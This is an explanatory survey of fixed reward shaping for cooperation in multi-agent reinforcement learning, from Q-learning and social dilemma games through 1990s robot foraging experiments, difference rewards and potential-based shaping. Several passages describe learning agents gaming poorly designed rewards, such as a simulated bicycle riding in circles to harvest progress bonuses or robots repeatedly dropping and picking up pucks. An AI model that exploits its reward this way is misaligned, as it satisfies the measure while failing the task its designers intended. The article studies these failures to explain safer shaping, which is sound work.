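# Fixed reward shaping for cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning, from early robot teams to sequential social dilemmas

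## Learning agents, social dilemmas and reward shaping

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the environment returns after each action, such as a point for a goal or a deduction for a collision. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment. When each learns to maximise its own reward, they can settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated. Game theorists call such situations social dilemmas. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to help agents avoid these outcomes by adding a designed term to each agent's reward, such as a bonus for sharing or a penalty for unequal outcomes. In the simplest schemes, the designer chooses this term before training and keeps it fixed.

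### How one agent learns

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a good algorithm to start from because a single line of arithmetic contains most of it. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every pair of a state s and an action a. The number estimates the total reward that the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as it can from then on. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. After each action the agent knows the reward r it received and the new state s′ it landed in, and it corrects one entry of the table:

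Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available to the agent in s′. The learning rate η, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the value in the brackets.

Suppose γ is 0.9, η is 0.1, and the entry is 2. The agent takes the action, receives a reward of 3, and lands in a state whose best action it currently values at 10. The bracket comes to 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, so the new entry is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3. The old entry was 10 below the bracket's value, and the update closes a tenth of that gap. The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry. On a small fraction of steps it picks at random, because otherwise it would never learn the value of actions that looked bad early on.

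Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries converge to their true values with probability 1. Their theorem requires bounded rewards, a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. It also requires, and this causes trouble later, that the average reward and the odds of each next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action.

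### Several agents at once

A second learner breaks that requirement. In 1994 Michael Littman proposed a more general model in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. A Markov game has a set of states, and each player has its own set of actions and its own reward function. All players act at every step, and the current state and their actions determine the probability of each possible next state. Each player tries to maximise its own discounted sum of rewards. With only one player, this is the ordinary single-agent problem, and with only one state it is a matrix game, which fits into one table of payoffs. Littman studied only two players with exactly opposed goals, and he pointed out that this restriction leaves no room for cooperation.

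The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to have each one run its own single-agent algorithm, learn from its own experience, and treat the others as part of the environment. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls such agents independent learners. The approach scales well and often gives good results, although it violates the assumptions behind the algorithms.

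When an agent's partner is also learning, the average reward for the same action in the same state can change over time. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Suppose cooperating earns an agent 3 if its partner also cooperates and 0 otherwise. While the partner cooperates nine times in ten, cooperating earns 2.7 on average. After about a thousand rounds, the partner has learned to cooperate only two times in ten, and cooperating now earns 0.6 on average. The first agent's table still holds estimates based on its partner's earlier behaviour. As the agent corrects them, its own behaviour changes, which in turn changes the partner's environment. This happens because the partner is learning, not merely because it is present. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that single-agent algorithms suffice again if the other players keep to one strategy, even a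 random one.

The practical effect of non-stationarity is less clear than the theory suggests. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, reports that independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings but can still perform acceptably. Littman trained two Q-learners against each other for a million steps in a soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid, a procedure he described as "not mathematically justified". The resulting policy won 76.3% of its games against an opponent he had programmed by hand. He then froze that policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the policy won no games against the challenger. Non-stationarity does not fully explain this result, because Q-learning looks for deterministic policies and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

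Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, were more relaxed about the environment changing as other agents learn. They kept this change in their model because they wanted to describe what happens when self-interested learners meet, and real learners face it too. Theory has been slow to catch up with practice. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) still studies whether learners without central coordination can efficiently find approximate equilibria when their interests are neither identical nor opposed.

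### Three games and two reasons to defect

The standard example of a social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The entries below are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 4 | P = 1 |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, S is the sucker's payoff, T is the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and P is the punishment for mutual defection. Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

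Leibo and colleagues count a matrix game as a social dilemma if its payoffs satisfy four conditions, the social dilemma inequalities:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The third condition ensures that steady cooperation pays more than taking turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs above, two players who take turns average 2 each per round, less than the 3 they would each get from steady cooperation. If T were 7, they would average 3.5, and taking turns would be better.

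The fourth condition contains the two reasons to defect, greed and fear. Greed is the gain from defecting on a partner who cooperates, T − R. Fear is the loss from cooperating with a partner who defects, P − S. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, uses the words only for these payoff differences, not for feelings. That reading also makes sense when the players are Q-tables. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, both differences equal 1. Two other games, with payoffs from Leibo and colleagues, separate greed from fear.

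| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | one cooperates, the other defects |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter whose partner goes for the stag gets 4 by joining in and only 3 by going for a hare, so the only reason to choose the hare is fear that the partner will do so. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can cooperate by swerving or defect by driving straight on. The worst result is that neither swerves, so a driver who is sure the other will defect does better to swerve and get 1 instead of 0. The only reason to defect is greed, the chance of getting 4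 if the other driver swerves.

Whether the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken all count as social dilemmas depends on the definition. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024) trace two definitions in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*. In the 1970s, Robyn Dawes required that each player have a dominant strategy, one that is better whatever the other player does, and that these strategies together lead to an outcome worse for everyone than another possible outcome. Only the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this definition. In 1983, Wim Liebrand dropped the requirement of a dominant strategy, so his definition also includes Stag Hunt and Chicken, and much of the literature follows him.

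The last column of the table lists Nash equilibria. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) defined an equilibrium point as a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy earns its player the highest expected payoff available against the others. A cell of a payoff table is therefore an equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because switching raises a player's payoff from 3 to 4. Mutual defection is one, because switching lowers it from 1 to 0. In the Stag Hunt, both are equilibria, because switching lowers a player's payoff from 4 to 3 under mutual cooperation and from 1 to 0 under mutual defection. In Chicken, the equilibria are the two cells in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Nash also allowed strategies that randomise, and proved that with them every game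 with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium. Stag Hunt and Chicken each have an additional one, in which both players choose by tossing a fair coin and earn 2 on average.

Repeating the game can make cooperation an equilibrium without changing the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting throughout earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 13. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation is worth 28.3. Cooperation is therefore a best reply, and two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. Perpetual defection is also an equilibrium, and Fatima and colleagues note that classical game theory does not determine which of several equilibria the players will reach.

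With learning agents, the answer depends partly on the learning rule. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) analysed a rule simpler than Q-learning on the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above. The players repeat an action more often if its payoff was above an aspiration level, here 2, and less often if it was below. They can settle permanently into mutual cooperation, since each then receives 3. They can also stay for a long time near a state in which each cooperates 37% of the time. Neither pattern is an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

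In all these games, cooperation is a single move. In a richer Markov game, it takes a series of actions. Leibo and colleagues call such a game a sequential social dilemma if the long-run payoffs of these longer patterns of behaviour satisfy the same inequalities.

### Adding to the reward

Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe shaping rewards as imaginary rewards that the designer adds to those of the environment in order to encourage desirable behaviour during learning. In symbols, the agent learns from

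r′ = r + F

where r is the environment's reward and F the shaping term. Nothing else in the algorithm has to change. If F is 1 in the earlier example, the bracket becomes 13 and the updated entry 3.1 instead of 3.

Shaping is fixed, or static, when the designer sets the formula for F and all its weights before training. The value of F may still vary from step to step. For example, the rule "add 2 whenever the agent cooperates" adds reward in some rounds and not in others. In dynamic shaping, the formula or its weights change while the agents learn.

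Designers have used shaping for two purposes, and the three games show why the difference matters. One purpose is to help agents reach a good equilibrium that the game already has. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is stable once both players reach it, but it is hard to get two inexperienced learners there together. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma poses a similar problem. For this purpose, F need not change which behaviour is worthwhile in the long run, and the form of potential-based shaping terms guarantees that they do not change it.

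The other purpose is to change the payoffs until cooperation becomes an equilibrium. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has no good equilibrium, so helping agents search for one is useless. But if both agents receive a bonus of 2 for cooperating, an agent facing a cooperator earns 5 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, while an agent facing a defector earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium of the game from which the agents learn. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* points to extensive research on changing payoffs to foster cooperation. *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* applies a related idea to artificial agents, whose internal incentives turn the original game into a different, perceived game with its own equilibria.

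How much of the dilemma the bonus removes depends on its size. It must exceed greed to make mutual cooperation stable, and exceed fear to make mutual defection unstable. With the payoffs above, any bonus over 1 does both. But if the sucker's payoff falls from 0 to −2, fear rises to 3, and a bonus of 2 makes mutual cooperation stable while leaving mutual defection stable too. The agents then face a Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation, 4 for exploiting, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The designer still has to get them to the cooperative equilibrium.

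Researchers judge the result by the original rewards, without F, because a designer can raise r′ at will. If F gives each agent 5 per round whatever it does, two permanent defectors will record 6 each while the environment still gives them 1. Bonuses of different sizes also put different schemes on different scales, and the environment's reward is the only scale they share.

A bonus tied to real cooperation can also mislead. If one agent receives the bonus of 2 and its partner does not, the first learns to always cooperate and the second learns to exploit it. The first agent's recorded reward of 2 per round looks better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, but the agent receives nothing from the environment. Babes and colleagues warn that careless shaping can produce such an unconditional cooperator. When they matched one with an ordinary Q-learner, the cooperator's median payoff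 was 0.105 per round, all of it from the Q-learner's occasional cooperative moves.

The usual measure for a whole group is the collective return, the sum of all agents' environmental rewards over an episode. This sum can rise even when one agent does worse. When a pair in the Prisoner's Dilemma moves from mutual defection to one-sided exploitation, its total per round doubles from 2 to 4, but the exploited agent's reward falls from 1 to 0. The individual returns therefore have to be read alongside the sum.

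## The 1990s: hand-designed rewards for sharing and teamwork

In the mid-1990s, most research on groups of learning agents dealt either with teams, whose members all received the same reward, or with opponents whose gains were each other's losses. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a game that fits neither category. Their Q-learners received only the game's ordinary payoffs, so the results are a baseline for schemes that add a shaping term.

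### Q-learners without shaping

Andrew Barto, who led the project behind this work, describes the set-up in his final report, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (1996). Each player received a reward of 0.3 for mutual cooperation and 0.1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector received 0.5 and the cooperator received 0. Sandholm and Crites set the discount factor high, at 0.95, to encourage cooperation.

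The simplest agent remembered only each player's last move. That gives four possible situations with two actions in each, so its Q-table had eight entries. Other agents remembered two or three moves, or stored their estimates in a recurrent neural network, which feeds its internal activity back in as input and can in principle retain information from much earlier in the game. Each pair of agents played 300,000 rounds. Sandholm and Crites scored the last 100 and averaged the scores over 100 games per pairing. The agents first chose almost at random, explored less with every round, and, with the standard settings, stopped exploring after about 6,200 rounds.

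Some agents faced tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy whose best replies are easy to calculate. Always cooperating with it is worth 0.3 / (1 − γ). Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 0.5 every other round and nothing in the rest, for a value of 0.5 / (1 − γ²). Always defecting earns 0.5 once and 0.1 in each later round. Cooperation is therefore best when γ is above 2/3, alternation when it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and constant defection when it is below 1/4.

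Sandholm and Crites tried 19 discount factors from 0.05 to 0.95, with 100 games at each. The table-based agent found the best reply every time, which was to defect at discount factors up to 0.2, alternate from 0.25 to 0.65, and cooperate from 0.7 upwards. At the usual discount factor of 0.95, table-based agents needed thousands of rounds to learn to cooperate, and neural networks needed tens of thousands.

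Two learners facing each other seldom reached clear cooperation. Pairs of table-based agents did best. Neither player ever exploited the other completely, but some pairs settled into lopsided loops, such as alternating between mutual cooperation and a round in which only one player, always the same one, defected. In that loop the defector averages 0.4 per round and its partner 0.15. The partner still gets more than the 0.1 that mutual defection would give, which may help explain why such loops lasted. If even one player used a neural network, the pair cooperated much less.

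The outcome also depended on settings unrelated to the dilemma. Agents cooperated more when they reduced their exploration more slowly. When neither explored, the initial values in their tables determined the result, and cooperation was frequent. The effect of memory is less clear. Sandholm and Crites list longer histories among the features of the agents that fared best, but Barto reports that pairs cooperated most when both remembered a single move. When one agent had a longer memory, it did only slightly better than its partner.

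Michael Littman and Peter Stone later confirmed the basic result and concluded that a good agent has to teach as well as adapt, according to Crandall and Goodrich in *Establishing Reputation Using Social Commitment in Repeated Games*. Tit-for-tat teaches by punishing defection, whereas a Q-learner only adapts to what its partner is doing. Dolgopolov, in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, has since proved for a wide class of such algorithms that learning always converges to one of two states, and that the learning rate and the payoffs determine whether the players end up cooperating or defecting. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) analyses learners with a one-move memory, and its first theorem, for learners that never explore, depends on their initial Q-values. Plain Q-learners can therefore cooperate, but a designer who relies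 on this has to get several unrelated settings right.

### Rewards for progress

A physical robot has to drive around for every trial, so it can't easily run the 300,000 rounds that a simulated agent can. Its sensors are also noisy, and a reward that arrives only when the whole task is complete may come too rarely for the robot to learn anything. The roboticist Maja Mataric addressed these problems by redesigning the reward, beginning with *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994).

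Mataric (1996), in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, described four wheeled robots that learned to forage by finding pucks and bringing them home. She programmed five basic behaviours herself (avoiding, dispersing, searching, homing and resting), and the robots had to learn when to use each one. They distinguished situations by four yes-or-no facts: whether the robot held a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was close, and whether it was night. This gave 16 situations and 80 combinations of situation and behaviour to evaluate. Mataric noted that a task this small should be easy in theory, but real robots could not explore it quickly or evenly.

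She made two changes to the reward. First, she gave each goal its own reward, so a robot no longer had to wait for a single one at the end. Second, she added what she called progress estimators, functions that reward or punish a robot according to whether it is measurably getting closer to a particular goal. A robot carrying a puck, for example, gains reward as it heads home and loses reward as it heads away. These functions give the robot feedback sooner and make it less likely that a lucky accident will reinforce the wrong behaviour.

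Tucker Balch later wrote the scheme out as a sum in *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*:

r_shaped = r_event + r_intruder + r_progress

The reward scheme is a form of fixed shaping. Its event term covers successes and mistakes, such as delivering an object or dropping it in the wrong place. The progress term covers movement towards or away from the delivery point. Only the intruder term concerns other robots, and it penalizes a robot for prolonged interference with them.

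Mataric tested the changes by comparing three versions of the reward over twenty trials: separate rewards with progress estimators, separate rewards without them, and ordinary Q-learning with a reward only for dropping a puck at home. She measured how much of the correct policy the robots learned. She argued that designed rewards make learning possible in noisy environments and speed it up in other environments, because they use what the designer already knows.

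Hand-designed rewards can create loopholes. A robot that earns a bonus for picking up a puck could collect it repeatedly by dropping the puck and picking it up again, unless the designer also penalises the drop. Mataric and Balch relied on judgement to rule out such loopholes. Theorists began to prove which bonuses are safe and which can change the equilibria of a game only in 1999.

### Sharing reward by radio

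Mataric (1997) reported two experiments in which robots exchanged information by radio while they learned. In one experiment, a pair of six-legged robots had to push a box towards a light, and the box was too large for either to push to the goal alone. Each robot could sense the direction of the light and whether its whiskers touched the box. Neither could sense the other robot or the angle of the box, so they pooled their readings and took turns choosing an action for both.

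After each action, both robots calculated the same reward from the pooled readings, positive if they had turned towards the light and negative if they had turned away. Because one robot had chosen the whole joint action, they did not need to work out whose move had helped. Both robots learned the desired policy in over 85% of the trials, taking 7.3 minutes on average. Each also specialised in the side of the box where it stood.

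The two box-pushing robots shared a goal, but the second experiment came closer to a social dilemma. Four robots collected pucks, and each could already do this alone. Mataric wanted them to learn two social rules, which were to give way when they met and to tell one another where the pucks were. A selfish learner has little reason to do either, because giving way delays its own delivery and may prevent it, and telling others where the pucks are brings it no benefit.

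Each robot used its own sensors to detect obstacles, pucks and its position. From these and its radio, it worked out whether it was at home, near pucks, near another robot, too near another robot, carrying a puck, or had received a message. It then chose between stopping, proceeding, sending a message and following one. It took the behaviour it currently rated best 60% of the time, followed the most recent message 30% of the time, and chose a random behaviour 10% of the time.

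The robots could not see what their neighbours were doing or how well it was paying off, so Mataric had them broadcast both over a short range. A robot received reward in three ways:

- The environment rewarded it directly when it reached its own goal.
- A nearby robot that reached its goal shared the reward. The robot that had given way to it was therefore paid for giving way, and a robot that had announced a find was paid when others followed the message and found pucks.
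- It earned a reward for observing and copying a neighbour's behaviour.

Sharing rewards can make giving way worth more than going first. Suppose a delivery is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and giving way delays a robot's own delivery by five steps. Without sharing, going first is worth 1 and giving way is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the robot that gives way also receives the full reward for the first delivery, giving way is worth about 1.59. Going first is still worth 1 if the robots are out of range by the second delivery. Both robots would then rather give way, and they could end up waiting for each other. Mataric's robots sometimes both yielded, but the noise in their sensors and motors was enough to break the deadlock.

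All four robots learned the desired rules in over 90% of the trials, taking 20 to 25 minutes on average. They still collected pucks individually but gave way and shared locations when they were close together. The group also took less time to collect a fixed number of pucks, which was Mataric's measure of overall performance. She expected selfish learners to fail because, without the shared reward, a robot gains nothing by yielding or sending a message.

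The method depends on robots receiving the same reward for the same behaviour when they are in nearly the same place at nearly the same time. Otherwise, a robot that copies its neighbour learns the wrong behaviour. The method also depends on honest broadcasts. Mataric programmed the robots to report and share their rewards, so no robot could withhold a reward or claim one it had not earned.

### Local, team and shaped rewards compared

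A designer can also go beyond sharing reward with a neighbour and give every delivery reward to the whole team. Balch tested this on a foraging task in which robots had to deliver red and blue objects to areas of the matching colour. He simulated teams of one to eight robots in five randomly generated environments. The robots were mechanically identical but began with different random Q-tables. They recognised situations by nine yes-or-no features and chose among six ready-made behaviours, such as wandering, approaching the nearest red object or carrying it to the red area.

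Balch trained the teams with three rewards. The local reward went only to the robot that delivered an object, and the global reward went to every robot whenever any robot delivered one. The shaped reward was Mataric's, but Balch left out the intruder term because the behaviours already made robots avoid one another.

All three kinds of team learned the task, but the teams with global rewards collected fewer objects. Teams with local and shaped rewards did about equally well, and neither differed significantly from the best strategy Balch had programmed by hand. The teams with shaped rewards settled on a stable policy soonest, but Balch recommended shaping only when speed matters. Otherwise he preferred to reward performance directly, since a detailed reward also reflects the programmer's opinions about how to do the job.

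Balch also wanted to know whether the robots would specialise. He sorted them into groups that behaved alike and calculated what he called the social entropy of the team:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of the robots in group i. For a team of eight robots, H is 0 if all behave alike, 1 if they form two groups of four, and 3 if no two behave alike. At every team size above one, the globally rewarded teams were the most diverse. The shaped teams were the least diverse at all sizes but one.

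In foraging, more diverse teams tended to perform worse. Balch argued that locally rewarded teams were uniform because each robot learned from the results of its own actions, so different robots were likely to reinforce the same action in the same situation. Under a global reward, by contrast, a robot is rewarded for whatever it was doing when a teammate made a delivery. Some of the diversity in globally rewarded teams may therefore have come from robots accidentally picking up different useless habits.

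In robot soccer, local rewards again produced more uniform teams, but the more diverse teams performed better, the opposite of the foraging result. This suggests that a shared reward can suit a soccer team even though it served the foragers badly. In *Integrating Learning with Motor Schema-Based Control for a Robot Soccer Team*, Balch used such a reward for his entry in RoboCup, a robot soccer competition, rewarding all the players when the team scored and penalising them all when it conceded. He tentatively suggested that the foraging and soccer results differed because a robot can forage alone, while soccer requires several players and leaves room for different roles. *Emergent Specialization in Swarm Systems* reports that when pairs of agents had to work together, policies that allowed the partners to specialise generally did at least as well as policies that forced them to be identical.

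### The trouble with one reward for the whole team

In a social dilemma, a fully shared reward has an obvious attraction: it removes the dilemma. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, and pay each player the sum of both payoffs. Mutual cooperation now earns each player 6, one-sided defection 4 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating is better by 2 whatever the partner does. (Researchers would later try sharing only part of the partner's payoff, in experiments from 2017.)

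When a whole team is rewarded or punished together, it is hard to tell which agents were responsible. Sałustowicz, Wiering and Schmidhuber (1998) called this the agent credit assignment problem. An independent learner receives only the team's total reward, and most of the variation in that total comes from other agents.

A simple case shows how the problem grows with team size. Suppose a team has n robots, and each robot except one delivers a puck in a given period with probability one half. The remaining robot can take an action that always adds one delivery or an action that adds none. It tries each action m times and compares the average team rewards. The true difference is 1, but the other robots' deliveries add random variation with a standard deviation of √((n − 1) / 2m). For the true difference to be twice this standard deviation, m must be 2(n − 1). The robot therefore has to try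 each action twice in a team of two, 18 times in a team of ten, and 198 times in a team of a hundred. This calculation still assumes that the other robots are not changing their behaviour as they learn.

A shared reward can also teach an agent to do nothing, which researchers later named the lazy agent problem. For example, a skilled robot might deliver ten pucks per trial when it works alone. If a beginner joins, delivers one puck, and gets in the way, the skilled robot might deliver only eight. The team's reward falls from 10 to 9 whenever the beginner tries to help, so the beginner learns to stand still and never becomes good enough to be useful. A local reward would keep the beginner working, because it would receive 1 for its delivery and nothing for standing still, but this reward would not reflect the two deliveries its partner lost.

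Shared rewards were still useful despite these problems. Barto's project also used one to train a team of elevators. In a simulated ten-storey building during the afternoon rush, a separate Q-learner controlled each of four cars. All four learners received the same reward, based on the squared waiting times of all passengers. No learner had direct access to the others' actions, so they had to learn to cooperate through the shared reward alone.

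Barto reports that after 60,000 simulated hours of training, passengers waited 14.9 seconds on average. The best conventional controller in the comparison averaged 15.1 seconds, and it used information about queue lengths that a real building would not have. The learners had a larger advantage in total time, including the ride, averaging 41.8 seconds against 47.1. These results suggest that credit assignment was manageable with four agents and very long training. When all four cars shared one pair of networks, one for each action, trained on every car's experience, the average wait fell to 14.4 seconds.

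### Difference rewards

Around the end of the decade, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a reward that keeps an agent's interests aligned with its team's but removes much of the noise. Let z be what all the agents do, and G(z) the group's resulting score. If every agent receives G, an agent that improves its own reward also improves the group's score. But this reward is noisy because it also depends on everything the other agents do.

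Now subtract from G some quantity h that agent i cannot influence. Suppose agent i changes its action while the others keep theirs. Since h stays the same, the agent's reward changes by exactly as much as G does. The designer can therefore choose any such h without giving the agent a reason to work against the group, and the best choice is one that cancels as much as possible of what the others contribute. Wolpert and Tumer chose the score that the group would have had without agent i:

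D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

This is the difference reward. When G is a sum of separate contributions, everything except agent i's own contribution cancels. In the example with n robots, D_i is 1 if the robot delivers a puck and 0 otherwise, so the robot can tell its actions apart after trying each one once, however large the team is.

The choice of reward is more interesting when agents affect one another. Suppose eight drivers choose each day between a short road and a long road. A driver on the long road scores 7, however many others take it. A driver on the short road scores 20 − 2k, where k is the number of drivers on it, because every extra car slows down all the cars there. The group's score G is the sum of the drivers' scores.

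| Drivers on the short road (k) | Own payoff there | Group score G | Difference reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 74 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 77 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 76 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 71 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 62 | −2 |
| 7 | 6 | 49 | −6 |

If drivers learn from their own payoffs, six of them end up on the short road. The sixth driver earns 8 there, more than the 7 it would earn elsewhere, while a seventh would earn only 6. With six drivers on the short road, the group's score is 62, but it would be 77 with only three.

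When k is 3, removing one driver from the short road leaves two there, who earn 16 each. The five on the long road still earn 7 each, so the total score falls from 77 to 67. The removed driver's difference reward is therefore 10, which is its own payoff of 14 minus the 2 that each of the other two drivers on the short road loses because of it. Removing a driver from the long road doesn't change anyone else's payoff, so the difference reward there is always 7.

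The drivers now reach the best arrangement by following their own rewards. With three on the short road, each gets 10 and would get 7 by leaving. A fourth would get 6 there, so it does better to stay on the long road and get 7. The shaping term F is a driver's effect on everyone else, so it works like a congestion charge. The resulting reward, D_i, is also a steadier signal than the shared score, G. For a driver on the long road, G ranges from 49 to 77 depending on the choices of the other seven, while D_i stays at 7.

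In a one-step problem like this, any joint choice that maximises G is an equilibrium under difference rewards, because no agent can raise D_i without also raising G. There may also be worse equilibria. For example, if two robots have to push a box together and both stand still, neither gains by starting to push alone. Difference rewards don't help the lazy robot either. The team delivers nine pucks when this beginner tries to help and ten when it stands still, so its difference reward is −1 for trying and 0 for standing still. The difference reward removes the noise that other agents cause, but it ranks an agent's actions in the same order as the shared reward does.

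In *Knowledge-Based Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mannion (2017) reports that difference rewards are a commonly used shaping method for multi-agent learning and have repeatedly improved both learning speed and the quality of the joint policies.

Difference rewards are also hard to design, because the designer has to know how to calculate G both for the actual group and for the same group without agent i. In the road example, this takes the formula for congestion and a count of the cars. Elsewhere it may take a simulator, or an estimate that each agent makes from its local observations. If a task lasts many steps, an exact calculation must also account for how the other agents would have behaved if agent i had never been there. Sometimes removing an agent has no natural meaning. The Prisoner's Dilemma needs two players, so the designer has to replace the missing player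 with a default move. If the default is defection and G is the sum of the two payoffs, cooperating always earns a difference reward of 2 and defecting always earns 0.

Someone has to choose G before the difference reward can be calculated. The choice is fairly simple for an elevator company, which owns all the cars and wants short waits. It is harder for the eight drivers, because moving from the selfish outcome to the best total raises the payoff of three drivers from 8 to 14 and lowers that of three others from 8 to 7. The difference reward doesn't determine who should take the short road, or whether the sum is the right thing to maximise. A designer who controls all eight cars can choose G and install the rewards. But if each driver owns a car and trains its software, the three who would lose have no reason to accept those rewards.

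## 1999 to 2012: shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. In their first experiments, progress towards the goal earned the agent a reward, while riding in the opposite direction cost it nothing. The agent ended up riding in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

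Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to four places in a row with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move between places costs 1, the last move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Going straight from the leftmost place to the goal earns 97. With a bonus of 3 added for every move to the right between places, a step right earns 2 and a step left still costs 1. An agent that shuttles between two neighbouring places then gains 1 per round trip and can continue forever, whereas going straight to the goal earns only 106 and ends the task.

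In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a type of bonus that rules this out. As Wiewiora (2003) explains in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The shaping term for a move from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the agent already uses. The potentials work like heights in a landscape: the agent gains reward by climbing and loses it by going back down. In Klassen's row, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 for the goal as well. A step right again earns 2, but a step left now costs 4. A round trip therefore costs 2, just as it did before there was any bonus.

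The same rule prevents foraging robots from earning extra reward by repeatedly dropping a puck and picking it up again. If carrying a puck has a higher potential than being empty-handed, a robot loses the bonus when it drops the puck. Mataric's bonuses did not have this form. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leaves them out because such bonuses may change the agents' goal.

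### Why the bonuses cancel

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Without shaping, its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Shaping adds one term per step, which the agent discounts like any other reward. The first three are:

- Step 0: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 1: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 2: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive part of each line reappears in the next line with a minus sign. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because everything between the two ends folds away. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these two terms shrinks to zero as n grows. The shaped return is therefore

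U_Φ = U − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change the state it starts in, so shaping changes the total for every course of action by the same amount, and whichever was best before is still best. In Klassen's row, shaping raises the total for the direct route from 97 to 106 and the total for a route with one detour from 95 to 104, so the detour is still 2 worse.

The argument works from any state, so it also applies to single actions. Klassen gives the result as Q_Φ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the order of the actions does not change. The equation holds for every policy, so a policy that falls slightly short of the best without shaping falls short by the same margin with it.

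Without discounting, the leftover term does not fade. The theorem then assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state where no more reward is available, and the equation above also requires that state to have a potential of zero. The goal in Klassen's row has a potential of 9, but this favors no route because every completed route ends there and gains the same 9. If a task can instead end in either of two states, one with a potential of 5 and the other with 0, the agent keeps a bonus of 5 for choosing the first.

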